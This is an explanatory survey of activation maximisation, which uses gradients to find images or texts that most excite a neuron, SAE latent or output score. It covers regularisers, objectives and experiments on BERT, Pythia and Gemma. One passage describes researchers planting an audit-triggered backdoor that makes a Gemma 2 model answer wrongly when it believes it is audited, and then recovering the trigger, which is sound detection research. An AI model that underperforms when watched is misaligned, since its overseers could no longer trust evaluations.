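# Activation maximisation in language models: using gradients to find text that most excites a single unit

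## Maximising a unit: from images to text

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one quantity inside the network and searches for the input that makes it as large as possible. Researchers developed the method on networks that classify images, where it is also called feature visualisation or "dreaming". The search is nearly automatic for images, because calculus gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and a picture slowly emerges from random noise. Language models contain similar quantities, but it is less clear whether calculus can find text that excites them, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount.

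Gradients can also be used to find text that strongly activates a unit, but the procedure that works on images fails on text because it ends in lists of numbers that match no words. Instead, the search uses the gradient to propose word swaps, then runs the model on each candidate text to check whether the swap raised the unit's activation. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) applied this search to the language model Pythia-12B and consistently reached higher activations than the best passages in a dataset did. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found existing versions of the search so prone to getting stuck that they redesigned both the starting point and the way of proposing swaps.

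### Units, tokens and embeddings

A neural network turns its input into numbers, then transforms them layer by layer until the last layer produces the output. A unit is any single quantity in this process that we can measure for any input, and its activation is its value on a given input. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.2 on "the train left at noon" and 7.5 on "take, for example, the train". This suggests that the unit has something to do with examples.

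The most familiar unit is the neuron, one entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, has 768 neurons at each text position in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 per position. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) samples from these neurons. A unit can also be an output score, such as the score an image classifier gives to "banana", or a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons.

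Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for some subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there was none.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a second network that takes in a layer's activations and learns to rebuild them from a much longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps most of the list at zero. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent, and a latent is more likely than a neuron to track a single thing. Latent 7827 in layer 25 of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B is labelled "references to specific tech products and their features" in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and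 Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). Such labels are guesses made by another language model from example texts. The same paper includes a latent labelled as being about the passage of time, but its strongest examples suggest that it tracks verbs that take a body part as their object.

Those strongest examples come from corpus search, the simplest way to study a unit and the standard against which other methods are compared. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and keep the passages that activate the unit most, say the top twenty out of a million. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this procedure MaxAct and describes a refinement that cuts each passage down to the words needed to keep at least half of the original activation.

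A language model does not read letters or whole sentences. It reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary includes "hands" as a single token and also fragments such as "##gles", where the two marks show that the piece continues a word. The model's first act is to replace each token by its embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens and embeddings of only two numbers:

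| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| green | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| red | (0, 1, 0) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The middle column shows the same choice as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. If the three embeddings are stacked into a matrix W, multiplying the one-hot vector for "red" by W gives (0.7, 0.5), the same result as looking "red" up in the table, because the zeros remove the other two rows. As Cardoso and colleagues explain, this multiplication has a derivative, unlike a table lookup. Writing tokens as one-hot vectors therefore makes it possible to take a gradient with respect to text.

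### Gradient ascent on an image

Corpus search also works on image networks, but it can leave unclear which part of an image activates a neuron, which led people to look for other methods. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron activated by a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the grass may or may not matter. The paper points out that an image built from scratch to activate the neuron is better evidence, because if grass appears in it, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass.

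Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Freeze the network. The weights stay at the values they reached in training, and only the image changes from now on.
2. Start from a random image x. Erhan and colleagues worked with 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes, and drew every pixel at random between 0 and 1.
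3. Run the network on x and read the unit's activation, f(x).
4. Compute the gradient ∇f(x) by backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks. The gradient holds one number per pixel: the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel alone became brighter.
5. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η∇f(x), where the step size η is a small positive number.
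6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the activation no longer rises by much.

A unit that depends on just two pixels shows the arithmetic. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ and start with both pixels at 0.5, so that f = 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1). With η = 0.1 the pixels move to 0.7 and 0.4, and f rises to 1.0. Another step would raise it again, and so would the thousandth, since brightening the first pixel and darkening the second always helps. To stop this, Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the image. They looked for

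x* = arg max f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

and after every step they rescaled the image to the average size ρ of the images in the dataset. For the two-pixel unit the solution is its own weights, (2, −1), scaled to length ρ. In the first layer of a network, then, the method only recovers what one could have read off the weights. It becomes useful further in, where f is no longer linear and a unit's weights refer to other units instead of pixels.

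Gradient ascent was not guaranteed to find a unit's maximum, because the activation can have many separate peaks and the method climbs whichever one is nearest. Erhan and colleagues started from nine different random images for each unit and were surprised to find that most of them led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. They concluded only that either they had been consistently lucky or units in networks like theirs tend to have one dominant peak.

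Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture. They had trained the network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their unit was the score of a class, and they replaced the fixed size with a penalty on bright or dark extremes, maximising S(I) − λ‖I‖² for an image I, where λ is the strength of the penalty. They used the raw score rather than the probability computed from it because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so an optimiser can raise it without putting anything relevant in the picture.

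The technique became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of bananas from noise. They also ran the process on ordinary photographs, amplifying whatever a chosen layer already detected until birds appeared in clouds. Their images optimised for "dumbbell" still show why the method is useful. The images included a muscular arm, which suggested that the network had seldom seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

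### Noise, and what suppresses it

Following the six steps above exactly on a modern image network produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture instead of a banana, even though the unit's activation on it is very high. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares such images to optical illusions for networks. Tuning the step size does not help. Optimising for long enough reveals some of what the unit detects, but the texture still dominates.

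Part of the explanation is that photographs make up a vanishingly small share of all possible arrangements of pixels. Training covers only that share, so nothing prevents a unit from having high activations on other images. Nguyen and colleagues call such images "fooling" images. This does not explain why the noise is so fine-grained, which seems to depend on the network's architecture. Many convolutional networks move their filters two pixels at a time to save computation. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, slides in steps of two over a blank 16 × 16 image, and the gradient of the summed outputs is computed. Each pixel meets only one weight, so one pixel in every four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get +1. The result is a regular checkerboard that reflects the filter's step rather than any object. Gradient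 ascent adds such a pattern to the image with every update. Pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping the largest value in each small patch, have a similar effect, and *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports measurements that identify them as a main source of fine-grained noise in gradients. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these effects were an important part of the explanation but admitted that they did not fully understand them.

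Most of the work on applying the method to images has gone into finding ways to keep out noise, called regularisers. The most direct is a smoothness penalty, which subtracts from the objective a term that grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels. Another way to smooth the image is to blur it slightly after each step, as *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) did. Smoothing removes noise because neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly similar, but it also removes some of the detail one wants to see, since edges are sharp differences between neighbours.

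Small random changes to the image also reduce the noise. Before every step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it slightly or rescales it, and then computes the gradient for the altered copy. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the filters loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, but a dog's ear remains recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps. They also changed coordinates, describing the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescaling the waves so that the optimiser no longer favoured the fine ones.

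The strongest measure is to have a second network generate the image. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the code) into a realistic image. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, and gradient ascent changes only the code. Since the generator can produce hardly anything but realistic images, the results look almost like photographs. This is also the weakness of the approach, because it is hard to tell what the unit contributed and what the generator would have produced anyway. The same group reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so a clear image should not be taken as a sign of success.

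Activation maximisation for images still has no standard procedure. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, showed that penalties and random shifts that worked well on older networks fail on larger and newer ones, where fine noise still gets through. They instead gave each wave in the image the strength it has in an average photograph and optimised only the waves' positions. *SALVE* (2025) applies the older procedure to SAE latents of an image network, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends activation maximisation to networks that generate images.

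The tension that runs through all these variants has a compact form in Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images. Of all the ways to choose images that reach some required average activation, the one that stays closest to natural images picks x with probability proportional to

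p(x) · exp(β f(x)).

At β = 0 this gives ordinary photographs unrelated to the unit. As β grows, activation gets more weight relative to naturalness. A regulariser acts as a rough stand-in for p(x), and choosing its strength amounts to choosing β.

### What the pictures showed

With the noise under control, researchers found that the units of convolutional networks follow a rough order by depth. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short companion to the longer article, lists the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Early layers of InceptionV1 contain units for stripes and for curves. The curve units come in families, and Olah and colleagues found that each member responds to the same curve, with a radius of about 60 pixels, at a different angle. They also describe a unit in a deeper layer that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. Its optimised image is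 informative even though no real dog could have the geometry it shows.

A single image can mislead, however. One unit's optimised image showed what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and one showed a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of a dog's coat. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much such pictures help someone predict what a unit will do.

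### The same steps with words

When the input is a sentence instead of an image, the method first runs into trouble at step 5. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, illustrate the difference with colour. A green pixel can turn red gradually, as its green value falls and its red value rises, and a screen can show every colour along the way, but there are no intermediate words between "green" and "red".

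There are points between the tokens' embeddings, though. In the three-token vocabulary above, the point halfway between "green" and "red" is (0.8, 0.3). A network can take that vector as input, and the unit's activation there has a gradient, so gradient ascent can start from it. The procedure fails because it ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token and, as Bäuerle and Wexler found, is often far from all of them. Replacing that point with the nearest token can lose most of the activation. Optimising a mixture of tokens that gradually sharpens into a single token works better. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports some success with this on small networks, but results on BERT have been unpredictable.

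The gradient also means something different for text. For an image it has one entry per pixel, and the optimiser acts on all the entries at once, in steps so small that each entry is a reliable forecast. For text one takes the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors, and it has an entry for every token of the vocabulary at every position: with 12 positions and 50,000 tokens, 600,000 entries. Each gives the rate at which the activation would rise if a little of that token were mixed in. But a real swap does not mix in a little. It takes the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and the new one's from 0 to 1, and the forecast for the whole jump,

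change in f ≈ g(new) − g(old),

where g stands for the gradient's entries at that position, extends a slope measured at one point across a distance over which the slope may change completely. The forecast can still pick out promising candidates from the 600,000. It cannot replace running the model on them.

Swaps also make the search depend more on its starting point. Erhan and colleagues saw nine random images converge on one pattern. Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches for a single neuron of Pythia-12B, each starting from a different random text, and the maximum activations they reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in nearly everything, including network size and algorithm, but with a spread that wide, one run on text proves little.

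The simple methods for keeping images natural do not carry over to text. A smoothness penalty works on images because neighbouring pixels are alike, but neighbouring words differ, so the same penalty would favour a text that repeats one word. A learned prior does carry over, and it suits text better than images because a language model already assigns probabilities to texts. It directly provides the p(x) for which image researchers need blurring, shifting or a separate generator, and sometimes it is the same model that is being studied. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the model containing the neuron and to measure how natural each text was. The old objection to generators still applies, because a well-formed phrase in the result may be there because the unit responds to it, or only because the language model assigns it a high probability.

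Imperfect images and imperfect texts differ most in how easy they are to interpret. People can recognise a dog in a noisy picture and ignore the noise, but noise in text is harder to ignore. Thompson and colleagues searched for texts after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog", excluding any that contained the word itself. One fairly natural solution began "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle" (*animaux* is French for "animals"). Another, which raised the score much further, read `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The`. The word "canine" is a clue, but a reader can't tell from the string whether the brackets and the stray 1 are essential.

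Text, however, has the advantage over images that it comes in ready-made pieces to which a concept can attach. Zhou and colleagues consider images harder to interpret because they lack such pieces and the meanings in a picture run into each other. When an image activates a curve unit, researchers have to judge by eye how much of the curve matters, but anyone can type in a text that activates a unit, change it one token at a time, and measure the activation after each change. One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and to "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues' search found the combination "i.e. for example", which activates the neuron more strongly, and the misspelling "exmaple".

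## Choosing the unit and the quantity to maximise

The "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B was a convenient target because its strongest activations have a single theme. Almost every text that Thompson and colleagues found with an activation above 5 contained a phrase that introduces an example, although many unrelated texts activated the neuron below that level. Another neuron in the same model, number 1,000 in layer 3, had no clear theme even at its peak. The search returned words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". It reached higher activations than the best passage in the corpus, but the results explained little. How much a search explains therefore depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to maximise.

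### Neurons, latents, directions and output scores

Neurons don't have to be constructed, because they are already in the model, but we do have to choose which numbers to count as neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into a shorter list. The numbers before the mixing are better targets. Because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, there is some reason for training to give individual numbers a role, and this reason no longer applies after the mixing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the units that make the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they took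 them from before the mixing.

Recent work has mostly moved from neurons to SAE latents. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model represents more features than a layer has neurons, and stores them along overlapping directions that do not line up with single neurons. Results on BERT fit this account: *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* found that single neurons did not seem to encode words, while well-chosen groups of neurons did. An SAE learns such groups. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the activation of latent i is

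f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training the SAE, and the function f sets low values to zero. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, chose latents because they offer a more precise target than neurons. Cardoso and colleagues had a practical reason as well. The Gemma Scope project has published SAEs for Gemma 2, and the website Neuronpedia lists the strongest corpus examples for their latents, so anyone can compare an optimised text with corpus search without paying for the corpus search.

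Latents also have defects, which Arora and colleagues list. An SAE rebuilds the layer's activations imperfectly, so the latents leave part of them unexplained. One concept may be split between several latents, or a specific latent may absorb some cases that a more general one should cover. Training the SAE also takes extra computation. With an improved way of ranking units, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour on verb agreement almost perfectly, and that SAE latents did no better. This is a good argument for using neurons to trace how a model produces an answer, but a weaker one for using them in activation maximisation, because a behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each also responds to unrelated things. The text that most excites such a neuron would still be hard to interpret.

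The search also works on an arbitrary direction v in a layer. Thompson and colleagues maximised

((x − μ) / σ) · v,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the activations. They tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers and could push the activations along them throughout the model, though less far in the middle layers. Whether a random direction means anything is another matter. In image networks, according to *Feature Visualization*, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

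A direction makes a better target when there is a reason for choosing it. Graham and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that the model was being audited. They then tried to recover this trigger by searching for texts that raised the scores of wrong answers. The search failed, and GPT-4o could always tell the resulting texts from real audit logs. Next they trained a linear probe to find a direction that separates texts with the trigger from texts without it, and maximised the activation along that direction. The new texts were much closer to audit logs and led to wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not have.

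### Objectives for output scores

A language model outputs one score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. These scores are useful for testing a search method because we already know what each one stands for, such as the score for "dog". Image researchers preferred such raw scores to probabilities. Besides the reason Simonyan and colleagues gave, *Feature Visualization* mentions a simpler possible reason, which is that gradients are harder to follow through the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities.

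For text, the raw score has a weakness of its own. Suppose that a swap raises the score of "dog" from 5 to 7 and the score of "cat" from 4 to 9. The target's score has gone up, but the model has stopped predicting "dog" and now predicts "cat". Thompson and colleagues therefore maximised the logit difference

score(dog) − highest score of any other token,

which is positive exactly when "dog" is the most likely next token. In this example it falls from 1 to −2. Small changes to a text can flip its sign. Their text about "animaux" had a logit difference of −1.58 when it ended in "startle a" and 0.97 when it ended in "startle your".

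A researcher who cares about only two continuations can instead subtract the score of one fixed rival. Graham and colleagues did this with short stories in which the search could rewrite only one sentence. In one story a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and the aim was to get the model to output that economists found it "rash" rather than "sound". The objective didn't specify which sense of "rash" was wanted, and the search filled the free sentence with shingles, fever and headache, which made the word more likely in the sense of a skin complaint.

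The most common shortcut is to put the target word into the text. Language models tend to repeat words that have already appeared, so without a ban, a search for "dog" often produces text that repeats "dog" several times. Thompson and colleagues therefore excluded texts containing the letters "dog", in upper or lower case. When Graham and colleagues inspected the results of the same search without a ban for 20 stories, it had inserted the target word in 8 of them. They recommend discarding such candidates during the search. A ban on exact words still allows closely related words, such as "canine".

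For a unit inside the model, banning words can hide the correct answer. If a latent responds to the word "quite", for example, the search should find a text full of "quite". It makes more sense to search without a ban first, then ban the word in a second run to see whether anything else activates the latent.

### Which token to read

A neuron or latent has a separate activation at every token, so the objective has to reduce several numbers to one. Image networks pose the same choice, since they apply each filter at many places in the picture. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a filter's response across the whole picture instead of at a single place. For text, the usual options are the activation at the last token, the maximum over all tokens and the mean. They can disagree completely, as three invented texts of three tokens each show:

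| Activations at the three tokens | Last | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Reading the last token favours the third text, the maximum favours the first, and the mean favours the second.

In models such as Pythia and Gemma, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. If the objective is the activation at the last token, every token in the text can affect it. If the objective is the maximum activation over all tokens, the tokens after the peak have no effect on it, so they aren't evidence of what excites the unit.

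Cardoso and colleagues read the activation at the last token. They note that this causes a problem when their method adds tokens one at a time to the end of a text, because each addition moves the reading position. For a latent that responds only to the token "foo", the best next token is always another "foo", so the text becomes "foo foo foo", even though better earlier words might have raised the activation further. They solved this by also inserting tokens in the middle, so that the context can improve while the last token stays in place.

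The mean should suit latents whose activation spreads over a whole passage, such as one that responds to French. Cardoso and colleagues measure this spread by dividing a latent's highest activation in a passage by the sum of its activations there, then averaging this ratio over several passages. The ratio is 1 for the first text in the table and one third for the second. In practice the mean has done worse. Graham and colleagues compared the two objectives on 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, counting only reasonably fluent texts. When they maximised and scored the highest activation, the search of Thompson and colleagues beat the corpus examples for 96 per cent of latents. When they used the mean for both, the search beat the corpus examples for only 67 per cent, even though those examples should have been easier to beat on the mean, since they had been selected for their highest activation and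 often had low means.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

Many units end in a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive input z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If z is −3, the unit's activation is 0, and it stays 0 after a small change to z. The gradient is therefore zero for every possible swap, and the search has no basis for preferring one token to another. Running the model on the candidates may not help either, because a swap that raises z from −3 to −1 is progress but leaves the activation at 0.

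This matters most for SAE latents, since they are built to be zero nearly all the time. Graham and colleagues kept only latents that were at zero on at least 98 per cent of tokens. A random starting text will rarely activate such a latent. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a variant of the ReLU that stays at zero until z passes a learned threshold, which widens the flat region. Neurons in newer language models cause less trouble. Llama 3.1, for example, uses a smooth activation function whose gradient is seldom exactly zero.

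The simplest remedy is to maximise z itself. Wherever an ordinary ReLU is active, its output equals z, so the text with the highest z also has the highest activation, and z still has a gradient when it is negative. Some researchers have simplified further and maximised the product of the layer's activations with the latent's direction, leaving out the offset and the threshold. Their values are therefore on a different scale from the activations that Neuronpedia publishes. Image researchers have also changed the network instead of the objective. The module documented in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* replaces a network's ReLUs for the first 16 steps with versions that let a gradient through where an ordinary ReLU would block it. The unit may have become active by the end of those steps.

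Units that end in a tanh, a function that levels off at 1, have the opposite problem. An input of 3 already gives 0.995, and doubling it to 6 adds less than 0.005. Many different texts can bring such a unit close to its ceiling, and the resulting activations differ too little to show which text suits it best. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* reports this for the hidden units of a GRU, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The paper instead sorts the units into groups that tend to be active together and maximises each group's mean activation. It is harder to bring a whole group to its ceiling with one text, so comparing search methods becomes informative again. However, the result describes the group and leaves open what any one unit does.

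### Limits on the text

The researcher also chooses the length of the text. The GRU experiments used 5 words, Cardoso and colleagues used 10 tokens, Thompson and colleagues used 12, and Graham and colleagues used 36. Others have used 20 tokens for latents in GPT-2 and Gemma. Short texts are easier to read, and they are faster to search because each extra position adds as many possible swaps as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Short texts suit latents that respond to a particular word, but a latent that tracks fiction or repetition may need more than 10 tokens of context. If such a latent activates weakly, the length limit could be the reason.

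Some tokens should stay fixed throughout the search. Input to many models should start with a special marker, and input to models trained for conversation should also have markers around each turn. Researchers who optimised texts for latents in the chat version of Gemma found that, directly after the opening marker, the model gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". Their objective included a fluency penalty, which favours likely tokens, so these fragments kept appearing at the start of their texts. The researchers solved this by placing the usual chat prefix, which opens the user's turn, before the part the search could change. The first words then made sense, although they did not vary much.

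### Two units at once

An objective can combine two units to test whether one text activates both. The obvious choice is the sum of their activations, a + b. In image networks, adding neurons this way can produce a recognisable blend, such as a black-and-white mosaic from a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron. However, a high sum does not require both units to be active. If one is easy to excite, the search can raise the sum by exciting that unit alone.

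Cardoso and colleagues used the L0.1 norm instead, following earlier experiments on SAE latents. For activations that are not negative it is

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

Raising a number to the power 0.1 shrinks large values far more than small ones, so the objective gains most when the weaker unit improves. The effect is large:

| a | b | Sum | L0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
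| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4,096 |

The first three pairs have equal sums, and the last pair has a lower sum. The L0.1 norm is higher for two activations of 4 than for activations of 9 and 1.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers tried to activate two latents in GPT-2 Small, for legalisation and Wonder Woman, on a single token. They tried a plain sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on the L0.1 norm. They also had to reduce the fluency penalty almost to nothing. The search then found a text on which both latents had high activations, though neither reached its maximum. Writing such a text by hand proved harder. After a few minutes the researchers had a sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis that ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent activated on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed".

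Some pairs of latents cannot be combined in this way. If one latent responds only to the token "syn" and another only to "bit", no text can activate both at the same position, because each position holds one token. Measuring each latent at the token where it is most active would avoid the conflict, but the search could then place the two tokens side by side, and we would learn nothing about how the latents combine.

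Cardoso and colleagues had more success when one latent responded to a particular word and the other to the wider context, since the last token can activate the first latent while the earlier text activates the second. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a search using a latent about magnets and the "syn" latent produced a text that mentions magnetism and ends in "syn". The search can also work when both latents respond to context. For a latent about magnets and another about the Marvel films, the optimised text contained the phrase "Stark magnet", which combines magnets with Tony Stark, the hero of Marvel's *Iron Man* films.

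## Gradient ascent on continuous stand-ins for words

Once we have a unit and an objective, the most direct way to search for a text is to copy the method that worked on images. From 2018 to 2023, several groups tried this by replacing the words with something that can change gradually, running gradient ascent on it, and turning the result back into words. Some replaced each token's embedding with a vector that could move anywhere, and others replaced each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. They could usually raise the activation, but most of the gain tended to disappear when they turned the result back into words.

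### Ascent on embeddings

Gradient ascent on pixels needs almost no change to work on embeddings. The program looks up the embeddings of a starting text and adjusts them by gradient ascent. After the last step, it "snaps" each vector to the token with the nearest embedding.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze used cosine similarity to measure how far the optimised vectors drift from real tokens in a small network. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and the optimised vectors averaged only 0.24 with the nearest word. Once the vectors were snapped to real words, the resulting texts excited the units less than texts found by corpus search.

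In 2023, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues ran a much larger test on BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They sampled 77 neurons in each layer, 924 in all. Each input was a single word to be optimised, placed between the two fixed markers that BERT expects at the start and end of a text. They optimised the 30,522 entries of the word's one-hot vector, which could take any value, and multiplied the result by the embedding matrix. They did this instead of optimising the embedding directly so that the optimiser could not change the position information BERT adds to it. The search was otherwise as free as one on embeddings. It ran for 5,000 steps per neuron without a regulariser, at a learning rate of 100 because it did not converge at smaller ones.

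With one-word inputs it is possible to check the answer exactly. Baeumel and colleagues ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT and noted which one activated each neuron most:

| Average over 924 neurons | Optimised vector | Best real word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine with the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The best real word reached only about 3 per cent of the activation of the optimised vector. The optimised vectors were 1.29 times as long as real embeddings, which is too small a difference to explain a 33-fold gap in activation. The gap narrowed somewhat in later layers but remained large in all of them.

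For comparison with the cosine of 0.124, "sofa" in BERT's embedding space has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit", and about half the vocabulary has a cosine with "sofa" between 0.1 and 0.2. *Language Model Features*, a web article about GPT-2 and Llama, defends optimising embeddings by arguing that a low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosines tend to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Comparing the value with chance takes this into account. A random direction in 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's embeddings, would have a cosine of roughly 0.15 with the nearest of 30,522 randomly placed vectors. BERT's embeddings are not randomly placed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the optimised vectors were no closer to words than random directions are.

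For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. Some of the lists of nearest words still look meaningful. For one neuron in the last layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". This list gives no grounds for calling it a neuron for contradiction, because the nearest word is so rarely the one that activates a neuron most.

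### Whether single neurons encode words

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They argue mainly that words use only about 3 per cent of a neuron's potential, so explaining a neuron in terms of words leaves out most of what it can do. They consider the optimised vectors the faithful description, even though nobody can read them.

The weakness of this argument is that it relies on how strongly a neuron could activate on inputs that never occur. BERT only receives the embeddings of its 30,522 tokens, and training does not directly constrain what a neuron does anywhere else. Suppose a neuron had an activation of 1.3 on "hands" and 0 on every other word. It would be a perfect detector for "hands", yet gradient ascent might find a vector between the words with an activation of 42. The ratio between the two activations would look just like the one in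 the experiment, so we cannot use it to determine whether the neuron encodes a word.

Baeumel and colleagues note that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the noisy images that unregularised searches produce on image networks. In their first trials, regularisers that pulled the vectors towards the region where words lie made the results more similar to words.

The choice of neurons also limits the conclusion, because the experiment used activations from after each layer's last mixing step, which are poorer targets than those from before it. BERT learned from longer passages, so a single word is an unusual input for it, and the paper leaves longer inputs to future work. These limitations don't show that single neurons encode words, and the evidence that neurons are often polysemantic makes it unlikely that most do. Real inputs would provide better evidence, for instance by showing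 how steeply a neuron's activation falls from its best word to its second best.

Their second experiment, on groups of neurons, gave more encouraging results. They took 100 words, 80 of them at random and 20 by hand to include common ones, and picked the k neurons that each word activated most. They ranked the neurons either by raw activation or by activation relative to the highest value that any word produced in the same neuron. Then they maximised the mean activation of the group and checked whether the optimised vector was nearest to the word they had started from:

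| Neurons in the group | 10 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word nearest, raw ranking | 1% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| Correct word nearest, relative ranking | 0% | 48% | 67% | 65% |

For the group belonging to "hilltop", the nearest words were "hilltop", "rooftop", "horizon" and "buckingham". The activations also became more comparable, with the optimised vector's activation only 1.7 times that of the word for groups of 450 neurons under the relative ranking.

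The procedure looks circular, as Baeumel and colleagues admit, because it uses a word to select neurons and then uses those neurons to find the word. But it does show that gradient ascent on continuous vectors can lead back to a real word. They also infer that BERT encodes a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons, which is harder to accept. The 250 neurons that respond most to "hilltop" roughly identify that word, so maximising their mean activation is close to searching for an input that produces the same pattern. The number 250 may reflect how much of that pattern the search needs rather than how BERT stores words.

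### Why the nearest word is a poor guide

Researchers met the same difficulty with soft prompts, which are short sequences of free vectors placed before a model's input and adjusted until the model does some task well. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that replacing these vectors with their nearest tokens produces gibberish and loses the whole improvement. They suggest this happens because tokens are so sparse in the embedding space that even the nearest one is usually far away, and because the model is never trained on the points between tokens, so its behaviour may change erratically there.

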